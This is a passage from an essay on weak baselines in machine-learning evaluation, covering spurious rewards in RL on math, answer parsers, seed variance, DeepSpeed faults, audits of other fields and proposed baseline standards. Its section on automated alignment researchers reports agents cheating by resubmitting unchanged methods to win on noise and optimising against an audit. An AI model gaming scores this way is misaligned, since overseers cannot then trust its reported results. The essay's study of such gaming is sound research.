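
The model rewarded for using a box scored about a point lower than the starting model did when re-measured. According to the digest, the essay reports a similar result for a paper on rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers. Once the untrained model used the standard answer format on GSM8K, it scored higher than the trained one.

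The gains in the last column are uncertain because the starting and final scores come from different test set-ups. If the better set-up would also have raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the original gains would be right. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models. They also accept that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model that saw no worked examples with a starting model that did, although worked examples are a low-effort baseline that training ought to beat.

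Experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest that a better prompt mostly raises the score before training. Their untrained 7B model scored 49.4% with the default prompt, 61.6% with Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt, and 63.2% with a prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project. But models trained with the default and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts finished with similar scores. The gain from correct rewards was about 29 points with the default prompt, so it would be only about 15 with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt.

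Answer format explains little of this sensitivity. A prompt that introduced each question as a "Math Problem" produced fewer readable answers than the default (72.1% against 78.9%) but a higher score (55.8%). Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, reports that reasoning is more stable when the training prompt matches the answer format a base model has already learned.

### Random rewards and nonsense prompts

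*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, is the nearest thing to a reply from the *Spurious Rewards* team. It reports that the original findings held with several prompts, but also that the untrained 7B model gained 19.4 points, reaching 68.8%, when a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin came before each question. That is only two points below the model trained on random rewards. Other random text did not always help, so the success of this prompt was partly luck. Even so, almost all the benefit of random rewards was available without training.

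The reported gain from random rewards grew between versions of the work. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a co-author's May 2025 post on the blog Interconnects, reported gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones. The June paper reported 21.4 and 29.1. Longer training may explain the increase. An early chart reproduced in Graphcore Research's review, *Spurious Rewards*, shows results after 150 training steps, while the June figures are for 300.

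Random rewards can have an effect because GRPO, the training algorithm, uses clipping. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out. But clipping stops GRPO from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 90% would have to rise to 108% to reach it, which is impossible. Clipping therefore never blocks increases for that token, but it does block decreases once the probability falls to 72%. As a result, the model drifts towards whatever it already tended to do. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards gave no meaningful improvement on average, although a few runs still did well.

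One thing Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to do was reason in Python code, even though nothing ran the code. About 65% of its answers did this before training, and they were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on the flawed rewards raised the share to around 90% or more. If each kind of answer had stayed equally accurate, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added

$$0.25 \times (60.9 - 28.0) \approx 8 \text{ points}$$

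so other changes must have contributed to the 21.4-point gain. The team found that rewarding answers without repetition also helped. Simply adding "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt gained 15.0 points.

Qwen2.5-Math may also have seen some of the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the 7B model reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, and it answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested the same kinds of reward on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards gave steady gains. Shao and colleagues saw a similar pattern on AIME, a competition with 30 questions in each year's test set. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's release, the alternatives to correct rewards all changed scores by between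 −0.4 and +4.5 points. Memorisation may not be the whole explanation, since Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offer a model of how random rewards can help even without memorised questions.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested a broader explanation. They examined several surprising claims, including that training on one problem can work as well as training on a whole dataset, and that rewards need not be accurate. They measured how good a model already was at a task using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Many of the surprising results appeared only where the model was already strong. On harder tasks, the model learned little from the unusual methods, while standard training with correct rewards still worked. This fits the results on Llama and OLMo models, which rarely benefited from random or wrong rewards.

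Random rewards are therefore a useful baseline for any new reward tested on Qwen2.5-Math. A new reward that gains 20 points on MATH-500 has done no better than random rewards.

There is also good evidence that training with correct rewards teaches a model something that a simple change in sampling does not recover. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with its trained counterpart on 120 AIME problems. Power sampling, which favours outputs that already have high probability under the untrained model, did no better than taking the most probable token each time. The team then generated answers with the untrained model but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain, so training had evidently improved a small number of important choices.

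### When the parser creates the gain

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a gain comes from where a model writes its answer. The study took outputs from untrained and trained models and scored them twice, once with parsers copied from public code and once with a parser that also recognised answers stated in ordinary text. If $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the gain according to the public parser and $g_{\text{fix}}$ the gain according to the more flexible one, the share due to format is

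$$\frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

After training in mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points on science questions when scored with a parser that accepted only boxed answers. With a flexible parser it gained 9.8 points, so answer format accounted for 68% of the original gain. Scoring the same outputs with two other public parsers showed a gain of 1.0 point and a loss of 1.8 points.

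Across four pairs of 7B models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain from training fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when a flexible parser read the answers, so answer format accounted for 82% of the original gain. The share was 77% when language models read a sample of the answers instead. The untrained models had stated most of their answers in plain text, and training in mathematics had taught them to put answers in boxes.

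This is not an estimate of how inflated published gains are, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some parsers to tests for which their developers do not use them. The format share was also only about 2% for a 32B model, though with a wide margin of error. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both untrained and trained models put nearly all their readable answers in boxes, so parsers that read only boxes caused almost no false gain. Parsing is therefore a greater risk for claims that training in mathematics improved other abilities.

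A trained model can also score higher by guessing on questions it used to leave unanswered, which is one of the problems *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes. If a model leaves 20% of four-option questions unanswered and training makes it guess at random on those, its score rises by five percentage points on average without any improvement in its ability.

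### Seeds, settings and the gains that survived

Even with a well-chosen prompt, a single test run can misstate the starting model's score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on small tests such as AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8. Low token limits also lowered scores by cutting off long solutions.

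One of the two models the team tested scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, a gap as large as many published gains, though the team describes differences between programs as generally small, at one or two points.

They then re-tested the starting and trained models, choosing the best settings for each and averaging over three or ten runs. The table gives mean scores across their six mathematics tests. The R1-Distill models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, while the other starting models are base models. The last column gives scores for the Qwen developers' own instruction-tuned versions.

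| Starting model | Start | After reinforcement learning | Developers' instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 48.4 | 48.0 to 53.0 (nine models) | |
| R1-Distill 7B | 64.1 | 64.5 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 25.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 32.7 | 40.3, 41.9 and 43.4 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 | 5.7 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 37.7 and 43.0 | 37.2 |

Most gains on R1-Distill models disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested them. For example, the reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the re-test these models averaged 48.0 to 49.0, against 48.4 for their starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues credit only DeepScaleR with robust gains. It averaged 53.0, almost the same as FastCuRL's 52.9, but they describe FastCuRL as overfitted because it gained less on AIME 2025. That test has only 30 questions,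 so it is weak evidence for separating the two models.

Gains on the Qwen base models held up much better, at 8 to 17 points for the 7B models. The paper's abstract calls improvements from reinforcement learning "modest", which seems to understate these gains. Its claim that instruction tuning remains superior, with one exception, is also debatable. On Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the best reinforcement-learned model scored slightly higher on average than the instruction-tuned version. According to Shao and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Qwen models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two approaches.

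Even this careful re-test may understate the ability of one starting model, the Qwen2.5 1.5B base model. It scored only 3.3% on MATH-500, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. Lyu found that almost all of the base model's outputs ran until they hit the token limit. A prompt with worked examples, or a rule that stops generation after the first answer, might have raised its score considerably.

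### Software faults in the standard baseline

The baseline for a training method is often a model trained another way, and it can be weak because of how researchers trained it. Researchers usually train a reasoning model to imitate worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. Several papers proposed mixing the two stages and reported better results. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to faults in the software used for the imitation stage.

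The more serious fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, a program can split each batch of examples into small pieces, calculate a correction from each piece, and add the corrections up before updating the model. With one memory-saving option on, DeepSpeed used the correction from the first piece but silently dropped those from the middle pieces. The fault dates from September 2024.

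OpenRLHF, another library, had a smaller fault in how it averaged errors. Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average error of 1.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average of 2.0. The average over all tokens is 1.9, but OpenRLHF would have averaged the two averages to get 1.5. This gave tokens in short answers too much weight.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults separately and together, and trained the imitation-only baseline three times in each condition. They also trained it with verl, an independent library. The scores are averages over six tests.

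| Software for the imitation stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| With both faults | 48.3 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| Independent library | 53.8 |

The close match between the last two rows is strong evidence that the repairs were correct. The mixed methods ran on verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the larger fault lowered only the baseline's scores.

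With the faults repaired, imitation followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5. A short version with 50 reinforcement-learning steps instead of 500 reached 55.6 on the Qwen model. It used 3.63 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, while the two mixed methods whose computation the team estimated used 6.65 and 8.76 × 10¹⁹, so extra computation does not explain its lead over them.

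One weak baseline came from its training settings rather than a software fault. SRFT, the best mixed method on the Qwen model, was compared with an imitation baseline that used one-tenth the learning rate and twice the batch size of the other papers. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced those settings, the baseline scored 48.3. With the other papers' settings it scored 53.8, which cut SRFT's lead over imitation alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

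Most of the published evidence that mixing beats the standard pipeline on mathematics no longer holds, but the mixed methods may still have some value. SRFT scored higher than the repaired pipeline on three tests outside mathematics (62.5 against 59.9), and nobody in these papers tried a mixed stage after properly run imitation training. Limozin and colleagues couldn't confirm that two of the five methods had used the faulty settings.

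### Tuning PPO and DPO

None of these re-measurements compares PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm often used with reward models, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on human preferences, but they show why such comparisons need equal tuning. The change in learning rate and batch size lowered SRFT's baseline by 5.5 points, which is more than the gain many papers claim for a new method. The DeepSpeed fault could also affect preference training, because it was in how the library combines corrections, which is the same whatever the model is learning.

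DPO has a further setting, $\beta$, which controls how far the model moves from its starting point. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the model in training. To bring the loss on a pair down to 0.13, the model needs $\beta\Delta = 2$. At $\beta = 0.5$ that takes a shift of $\Delta = 4$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it takes 20. A low $\beta$ therefore allows much more drift. PPO's drift penalty has a similar role.

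Testing DPO at a single $\beta$ has the same problem as testing best-of-n at a single n. ARGS's slim lead over reinforcement learning is also hard to interpret, because that baseline used default settings. A lead of a few points for PPO, DPO or a new variant means little unless the researchers tuned both methods on held-out data.

### From checked mathematics to learned rewards

We can't assume that gains from training on learned preferences are inflated by the same amount as gains in mathematics. The inflation in mathematics depended partly on Qwen's unusual strength on MATH-500 and on parsers, which open-ended answers don't need. A mathematics score also measures correctness directly, while reward hacking can raise a reward model's score.

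The starting model can be just as weak in preference training. If it has a poor prompt, a judge will prefer the trained model more often, and the win rate will include gains that a better prompt could have produced. WebGPT's imitation-trained model, for example, looked much weaker before the team tuned it. Training with a deliberately crude reward is also a useful comparison. Random rewards showed that some gains on Qwen depended little on correct answers, and Singhal and colleagues found much the same for learned preferences when they tested a reward based only on length.

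## Why do weak baselines persist?

Researchers who audited other fields also found weak baselines, along with some evidence of their causes. The best-documented causes are uneven tuning and baseline scores copied from earlier papers. Critics also blame reviewers for rewarding novelty, an explanation that is plausible but largely untested.

### Audits of other fields

One of the earlier audits was in information retrieval, the study of search engines. *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) tabulated the scores that papers had reported on shared test collections over about a decade. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) reran neural networks that recommend items such as films and compared them with much simpler programs. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested metric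 learning methods, which train a network to place similar images close together. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined claims that machine learning solves the equations of fluid flow faster than standard software.

| Field | Checked | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | 108 papers | Did reported scores rise between 1998 and 2008? | No upward trend on the main search tasks |
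| Recommender systems | 18 papers, 7 of them reproducible | Does the new method beat simple, tuned ones? | 6 of the 7 often lost |
| Metric learning | 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 | Which method is best with the same network and equal tuning? | Old and new methods scored about the same |
| Fluid equations | 76 papers claiming to beat standard solvers | Did the paper use an efficient solver and compare at equal accuracy or equal running time? | 60 papers (79%) did not |

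Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues noted in a companion paper, *Improvements that don't add up* (2009), that dozens of the search-engine experiments reported gains, often statistically significant ones. Each new system beat its own baseline, but many baselines were so low that the improved system was no better than older ones. On one collection, a free search program called Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. The best systems from the original competitions outscored almost everything that came later, so the field had room to improve. Scores did keep rising on one web-search task, which shows that the audit could detect progress.

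In the recommender audit, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings for each simple method and used the published best settings for the neural ones. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method under test. Only one neural method clearly beat the simple ones, and it did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 12 reproducible methods, 11 of which could be beaten by simple ones.

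Many metric-learning papers reported scores more than double those of a classic method from 2006. When Musgrave and colleagues tuned all the methods equally, then on the most familiar measure the 2006 method scored highest on one of three datasets and trailed the best newer method by three or four points on the other two.

McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the fluid papers with stronger standard solvers, which beat the machine-learning method in seven. In another case, a thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, still a useful gain. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

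*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, November 2026) is less discouraging, since most of the specialised methods it tested held up against a simple and fairly strong alternative. The study took 24 published language-processing papers and replaced each one's predictor with Jev, a general model that chooses among given answers. With a written question and no training, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets and scored significantly lower on 30. Those 12 included only 4 of the 38 test sets where researchers had trained their method on the paper's own labelled examples, but all eight where they had not. The overall share of about a quarter is not an estimate for the field, because Šuppa and Kopčan picked 15 of the papers as likely hard cases.

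Auditors probably tend to choose fields where they already suspect a problem. The four older audits show that weak baselines can mislead a whole field for years, but they can't show how many fields have the problem.

### Copied scores and uneven tuning

Musgrave and colleagues found the most direct evidence that papers copy weak baseline scores. Newer papers listed very low scores for two classic methods, and some of these scores seem to come from a single 2016 paper. The 2016 team trained one method on only N/2 pairs of images from each batch of N, although the method can use every pair. In a batch of 32, that is 16 of 496 pairs. For the other method, the team set an important parameter to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of rerunning the methods.

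A weak method can also become the standard baseline. Several recommender papers compared their methods with a neural method from 2017, which Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found was worse than simple methods on one dataset and worse than a standard linear model on another. Alignment researchers also copy scores from other papers. For example, the PSR paper copied AxBench's prompting scores.

The audits also show that uneven tuning can create a gain. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) cites a study of language models that traced a series of improvements to better tuning, although the original papers had credited new network designs. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. In metric learning, a widely cited 2017 paper used a newer underlying network than the competing methods. On one dataset, that network scored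 48.7% before any metric learning, compared with 41.1% for the network the competing methods used.

These audits did not measure how much time authors spent tuning their own method compared with the baseline. Most of the recommender papers reported too little about baseline tuning for anyone to tell. The claim that authors work harder on their own method is therefore an inference from the results, though a very natural one. SRFT's poorly tuned imitation baseline fits this explanation but could equally have been an honest mistake.

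Weak baselines can become common in published papers even if most researchers are careful. Suppose 200 teams test ideas that do not work. Half use a strong baseline, and 5 of those 100 teams see a gain by luck. The other half use a weak baseline, and 80 of them see a gain. If only the teams with gains publish, 80 of the 85 papers (94%) have a weak baseline, although only half the teams used one.

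There is some evidence of such a filter. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for equations like these, McGreivy and Hakim found that 220 of the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results mentioned only positive ones. They also compared two groups of papers on fluid equations. All 76 papers in the first group claimed to be faster than standard solvers or to need less computation, and 80% said so in the abstract. Of the 60 papers in the second group, which covered a technique that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers, only 8% mentioned relative speed in the abstract and 12% mentioned it anywhere.

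McGreivy and Hakim consider this evidence of biased reporting, but not proof. Researchers who use a slow technique may see no reason to report its speed because they care about something else. But different aims seem unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as 80% to 8%.

### Do reviewers reward the wrong things?

According to Lipton and Steinhardt, machine learning reviewers put a high value on technical novelty, and authors may add complicated parts to satisfy them. A simple baseline that does nearly as well makes a new method look unnecessary, so authors who expect reviewers to want novelty have little reason to look for such a baseline.

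Most of the evidence on why weak baselines persist is personal experience. For example, when Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations, and meant this as a realistic comment on how reviewing works. Lipton and Steinhardt label their discussion of causes as speculation. They suggest that the field has grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers, and that reviewers accept flawed papers because researchers may submit a rejected paper elsewhere unchanged. Press coverage and investors' interest could add to the pressure for impressive results.

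Armstrong and colleagues showed that reviewers approved many papers with demonstrably weak results. This means that papers with weak baselines can be published, but it doesn't show that reviewers prefer such papers. Testing for that preference would also require the rejected papers, which none of the audits included.

McGreivy and Hakim argue that, other things being equal, papers with weak baselines or biased reporting are more likely to get into prestigious venues and attract citations. Their own list of papers gives no sign that weak baselines bring more citations. Of the 38 most-cited papers, 29 had weak baselines, compared with 31 of the 38 least-cited. This is a crude check, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and a paper's subject also affects how often it is cited.

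### Cost, expertise and ageing models

Careful tuning can take a lot of computation and time. Musgrave and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method and trained four models per setting, or 200 models per method on each dataset. A full search across 14 methods and three datasets would take 8,400 models. Tuning a single neural recommender can take days or weeks, even on a small dataset. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that extra experiments are sometimes not worth the delay. They cite a celebrated image recognition paper that combined several techniques without testing each one separately. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but the results were so good and the experiments took so much computation that delaying the paper might have hurt the field more than omitting the tests.

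The extra work of running simple baselines is a poor explanation for leaving them out. Many fluid dynamics papers compared a fast, approximate neural network with a slow, highly accurate solver. A fair comparison would have used the solver on a coarser grid, which takes less computation. In alignment, ARGS already used both models that best-of-n requires. Lipton and Steinhardt estimate that meeting their standards often takes only a few more days of experiments.

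Lack of expertise explains weak baselines better in fluid dynamics than in alignment research. Even specialists in fluid dynamics struggle to predict which standard solver will be fastest on a given equation, and they publish few benchmarks that outsiders could consult. Alignment researchers need no special expertise to run baselines such as a better prompt or a majority vote.

Baselines also age quickly when they depend on a language model. Šuppa and Kopčan could compare Jev with a paper's own prompted-model baseline on 30 test sets. On 22 of them, Jev scored higher or at most half a point lower. The table gives two examples, with scores in per cent.

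| Task | Paper's prompted model | Jev | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting scientific papers into 53 subjects | 54.9 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Identifying the stance of social-media posts | 49.9 | 60.7 | 81.2 |

Against the newer baseline, the first method goes from 15 points ahead to 9 points behind, while the second keeps about two thirds of its lead. The change may not be due entirely to newer models, because Šuppa and Kopčan wrote careful questions from each paper's own definitions, and a 2026 model could have seen some of the public test sets in training.

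### When a missing baseline is reasonable

Sometimes the baseline did not exist yet. Šuppa and Kopčan used a version of Jev from September 2026, so a paper from 2024 could not have included it. The older paper's comparison is now out of date, but the omission was not a mistake. This excuse does not apply to best-of-n in the three decoding papers examined earlier, since WebGPT had already shown in 2021 how strong that baseline was.

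A paper may also lack a strong baseline because its purpose doesn't require one. Eight of the 108 papers in the information-retrieval audit were about making search more efficient, which doesn't require starting from the most accurate system. Constitutional AI is a similar case, because it needed good training data rather than good first answers. Zaghir, Naguib and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering paradigms for medical applications*, found that 64% of 78 medical papers using hand-written prompts had no baseline apart from other prompts. However, a dozen of the papers were about medical licensing exams, and a researcher testing whether ChatGPT would pass such an exam mainly needs to know the pass mark. Comparison with existing software is needed when a researcher recommends ChatGPT for a task such as reading patient records.

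Speed can also rule out a baseline. Best-of-16 may be too slow or expensive for a voice assistant, so a team building one could reasonably compare only methods that generate a single output. This is a better reason to omit best-of-16 when evaluating activation steering than when evaluating ARGS or RAIN, which are themselves slower than plain sampling.

### Baselines when AI systems do the research

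AI systems now do some alignment research, which raises the question of what to compare them with. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten failures in small open models through training, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them on several benchmarks and building on one another's results.

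The human baseline consisted of 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then implemented it, but the researcher had no chance to see the results and improve it. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between humans and AI. They warn that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since people at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and motivation. The human baseline may therefore be weak. They also note that the AI result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, which biases it upwards.

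The best-of-n formula shows roughly how much the number of attempts matters. There were about four human ideas per failure. If the AI methods and human ideas were independent draws of equal quality, the best one would come from the AI side with probability 150/(150 + 4), or 97%, and the AI side would win on all seven failures more than 80% of the time. The number of wins is therefore weak evidence that the agents have better ideas than people, but it supports the paper's more modest claim that agents can supply many promising methods.

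The humans had far fewer attempts than the agents, but not obviously a smaller budget. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, while one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. These figures leave out the computing time the agents needed to train and test their methods.

In a better-matched experiment, 30 AI searches started from a human idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. This suggests the agents did not need a human's starting idea, but it doesn't show how they would compare with a person who could run experiments and revise.

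The other main comparison was with the untrained model, which shows only that the methods were better than doing nothing. A stronger baseline would be the published technique the search started from, tuned with as many attempts as the agents had. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one approach from 2023, so comparing them with that approach would show how much the agents' own changes added. The methods grew more complicated during every search, and the more complicated ones scored higher overall. But among methods from the same stage of a search, that relationship weakened or reversed, so complexity itself probably did not cause the higher scores.

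A separate test used a much stronger baseline, the released Claude Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's full alignment training. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, and the best model it produced scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimised directly for that audit, so the real gap may be wider.

Automated researchers can also exploit noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. The agents could not weaken the baseline because a separate program measured it before they began. The people who set up the search therefore decide how strong the baseline is. Adding another baseline would take about as much computing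 time as one of the agents' 150 attempts.

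## Which baselines should a paper report, and how should it run them?

Conferences already tell reviewers to watch for badly tuned baselines, but they rarely specify which baselines a paper needs or how much computation each should get. A useful standard has to cover both without making every team run every alternative. The simplest way to limit the work is to require only the baselines that could show a paper's claim to be false.

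### Existing standards

Kamoi and colleagues end their survey of self-correction with a checklist that matches the required experiments to a paper's claim. A paper claiming that self-correction beats other methods, for example, has to include strong baselines "using comparable computational cost". A separate checklist for negative results requires researchers who report that self-correction fails to have tested it with strong prompts, because a re-test can be as unfair as the original experiment.

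Mirzaei asks that papers on inference-time methods also report a curve of accuracy against generated tokens for repeated sampling, on the same questions and model.

Conference rules cover more kinds of paper but are less specific. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs several of the main conferences on language processing, told reviewers in its *Peer Review Policies* (2023) to check that the baseline is strong and well tuned whenever performance is one of a paper's selling points. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system for ACL conferences, now lists under-tuned baselines among the common problems in papers and specifies that tuning includes prompts. It also warns reviewers about missing significance tests and unvalidated language-model judges.

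Authors who submit to ACL Rolling Review fill in a checklist about their total computation, how they chose their settings, and whether each score is an average, a maximum or the result of a single run. The checklist does not mention baselines, so authors could answer it fully while describing only how they tuned their own method. They may also answer "no" to a question if they explain why.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has no general rule on baselines in its reviewing criteria. Under the *2026 Reviewing Guidelines*, reviewers of ordinary papers judge whether the evidence supports the claims. Only the criteria for "use-inspired" papers, which address a particular real-world need, include an instruction to compare new methods with baselines. For competitions, NeurIPS asks more directly whether baselines are "available and credible". Authors must also confirm in the *Paper Checklist*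 that their main claims match their results. A reviewer could cite this requirement against a paper that claims to beat existing methods but compares its method only with plain sampling.

NeurIPS also accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, but the result has to contradict a popular belief. A re-test showing that a famous method loses to best-of-n might qualify, but the same finding about an obscure method probably would not, even if several later papers had used it as their baseline.

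### A proposed minimum set

The table below is a proposal for papers claiming that a method beats simple alternatives. No conference has adopted it as a rule. It assumes that these papers also report plain sampling.

| Family | Minimum baselines | Failure they guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A tuned instruction prompt; best-of-n with the same reward model, at several values of n | The ARGS team had both models that best-of-n requires but did not run it |
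| Self-critique and debate | A first prompt that contains the critique's criteria; self-consistency at equal cost, or a judge choosing among samples if answers cannot match exactly; for debate between different models, a vote across those models | A clearer first prompt beat Self-Refine's seven calls by 20 points; a vote over nine answers beat debate by 5 |
| Steering | A prompt written for each behaviour, at several degrees of emphasis; a filter on finished answers if the claim is that users cannot override the method | A fixed prompt template reduced relevance almost three times as much as prompts written for each concept |
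| Reward models | A tuned Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data; a current prompted judge with written criteria; length alone; majority voting where answers can match | The WebGPT reward model in one study had learned little except length; voting beat nine process reward models |
| Training against a reward | The starting model with a tuned prompt and a flexible answer parser; best-of-n from that model with the same reward; the standard training method, properly tuned; a crude reward, such as length or a coin flip | Random rewards appeared to add 21 points on MATH-500; a software fault took 5 points off an imitation-trained baseline |

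The crude reward is the most debatable baseline because it needs its own training run. If earlier work found that random rewards do not raise a model's scores, a team using that model could reasonably cite that work instead of running the baseline.

Whether best-of-n or a trained model uses less computation depends on how many questions the system will answer. Suppose training takes as much computation as writing 10 million answers, and scoring an answer takes as much as writing it. Best-of-16 then uses as much computation per question as writing 32 answers, while the trained model writes only one, so training uses less computation in total after about 320,000 questions. This dependence can also make best-of-n seem an odd baseline for a training method, but a paper can report the break-even point in one sentence.

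### State the claim and share the information

Before choosing baselines, a team should state its claim in a sentence that names the alternative, the resource held equal and the measure of success. For example, "Our decoder gives better advice than best-of-n with the same reward model and the same computation" determines a baseline, while "Our decoder improves alignment" is too vague to do so.

It should also choose the smallest gain worth detecting, because that determines how many test questions it needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the difference between two methods' scores on the same question. To detect a true average difference of $\delta$ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test needs about

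$$n = \frac{7.85\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions. In Miller's example, $s^2$ is 1/9 and a three-point difference requires 969 questions. Detecting half that difference would require four times as many. MATH-500 and AIME are both much smaller than that, so papers that use them often claim gains too small for the test to detect reliably.

Next, the team lists everything its method can use, including criteria in the prompts, worked examples, search tools, extra models and labelled data. The baseline should get every item it can practically use. The criteria from a critique step can go into the baseline's first prompt. Some of the example texts used to build a steering vector can go into the prompt of the baseline that steering is compared with. If a tree search uses a preference-trained model to score partial answers, best-of-n should be allowed to use that model too.

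### Tune both sides on held-out data

Tuning should use different questions from the final test. Suppose a team tries 40 equally good settings, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the 40 will appear to be about three points better than it is. If the team chose it on the test questions, the paper would report those three points as a gain.

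The number of configurations tried is a reasonable proxy for tuning effort, which is hard to measure directly. The *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) from NAACL, a language-processing conference, asked authors to report the number of training and evaluation runs, the range searched for each setting, and how they chose the final configuration. A paper should give those details for the baseline as well as the method. For best-of-n, the settings worth searching are the prompt, the temperature and n.

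Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature and similar settings separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across tests. They also recommend using the chat format each instruction-tuned model expects and an output limit high enough for the model to finish. Their re-tests of reasoning models showed that these choices can matter more than the method.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to make scores less noisy, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make the noise worse. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling cannot reduce. Sampling several answers per question and averaging their scores is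 a better way to reduce noise.

### Measure the whole cost and draw the curve

The cost of a method includes discarded candidates, critiques, messages between debaters and every call to the reward model. If the models differ in size, adding up their tokens is misleading. A reasonable approximation weights the tokens by model size:

$$C = P_L\,t_L + P_R\,t_R$$

Here $P_L$ and $P_R$ are the numbers of parameters in the language model and the reward model, and $t_L$ and $t_R$ are the numbers of tokens each model reads or writes. A token is not counted again if the program reuses its stored intermediate results.

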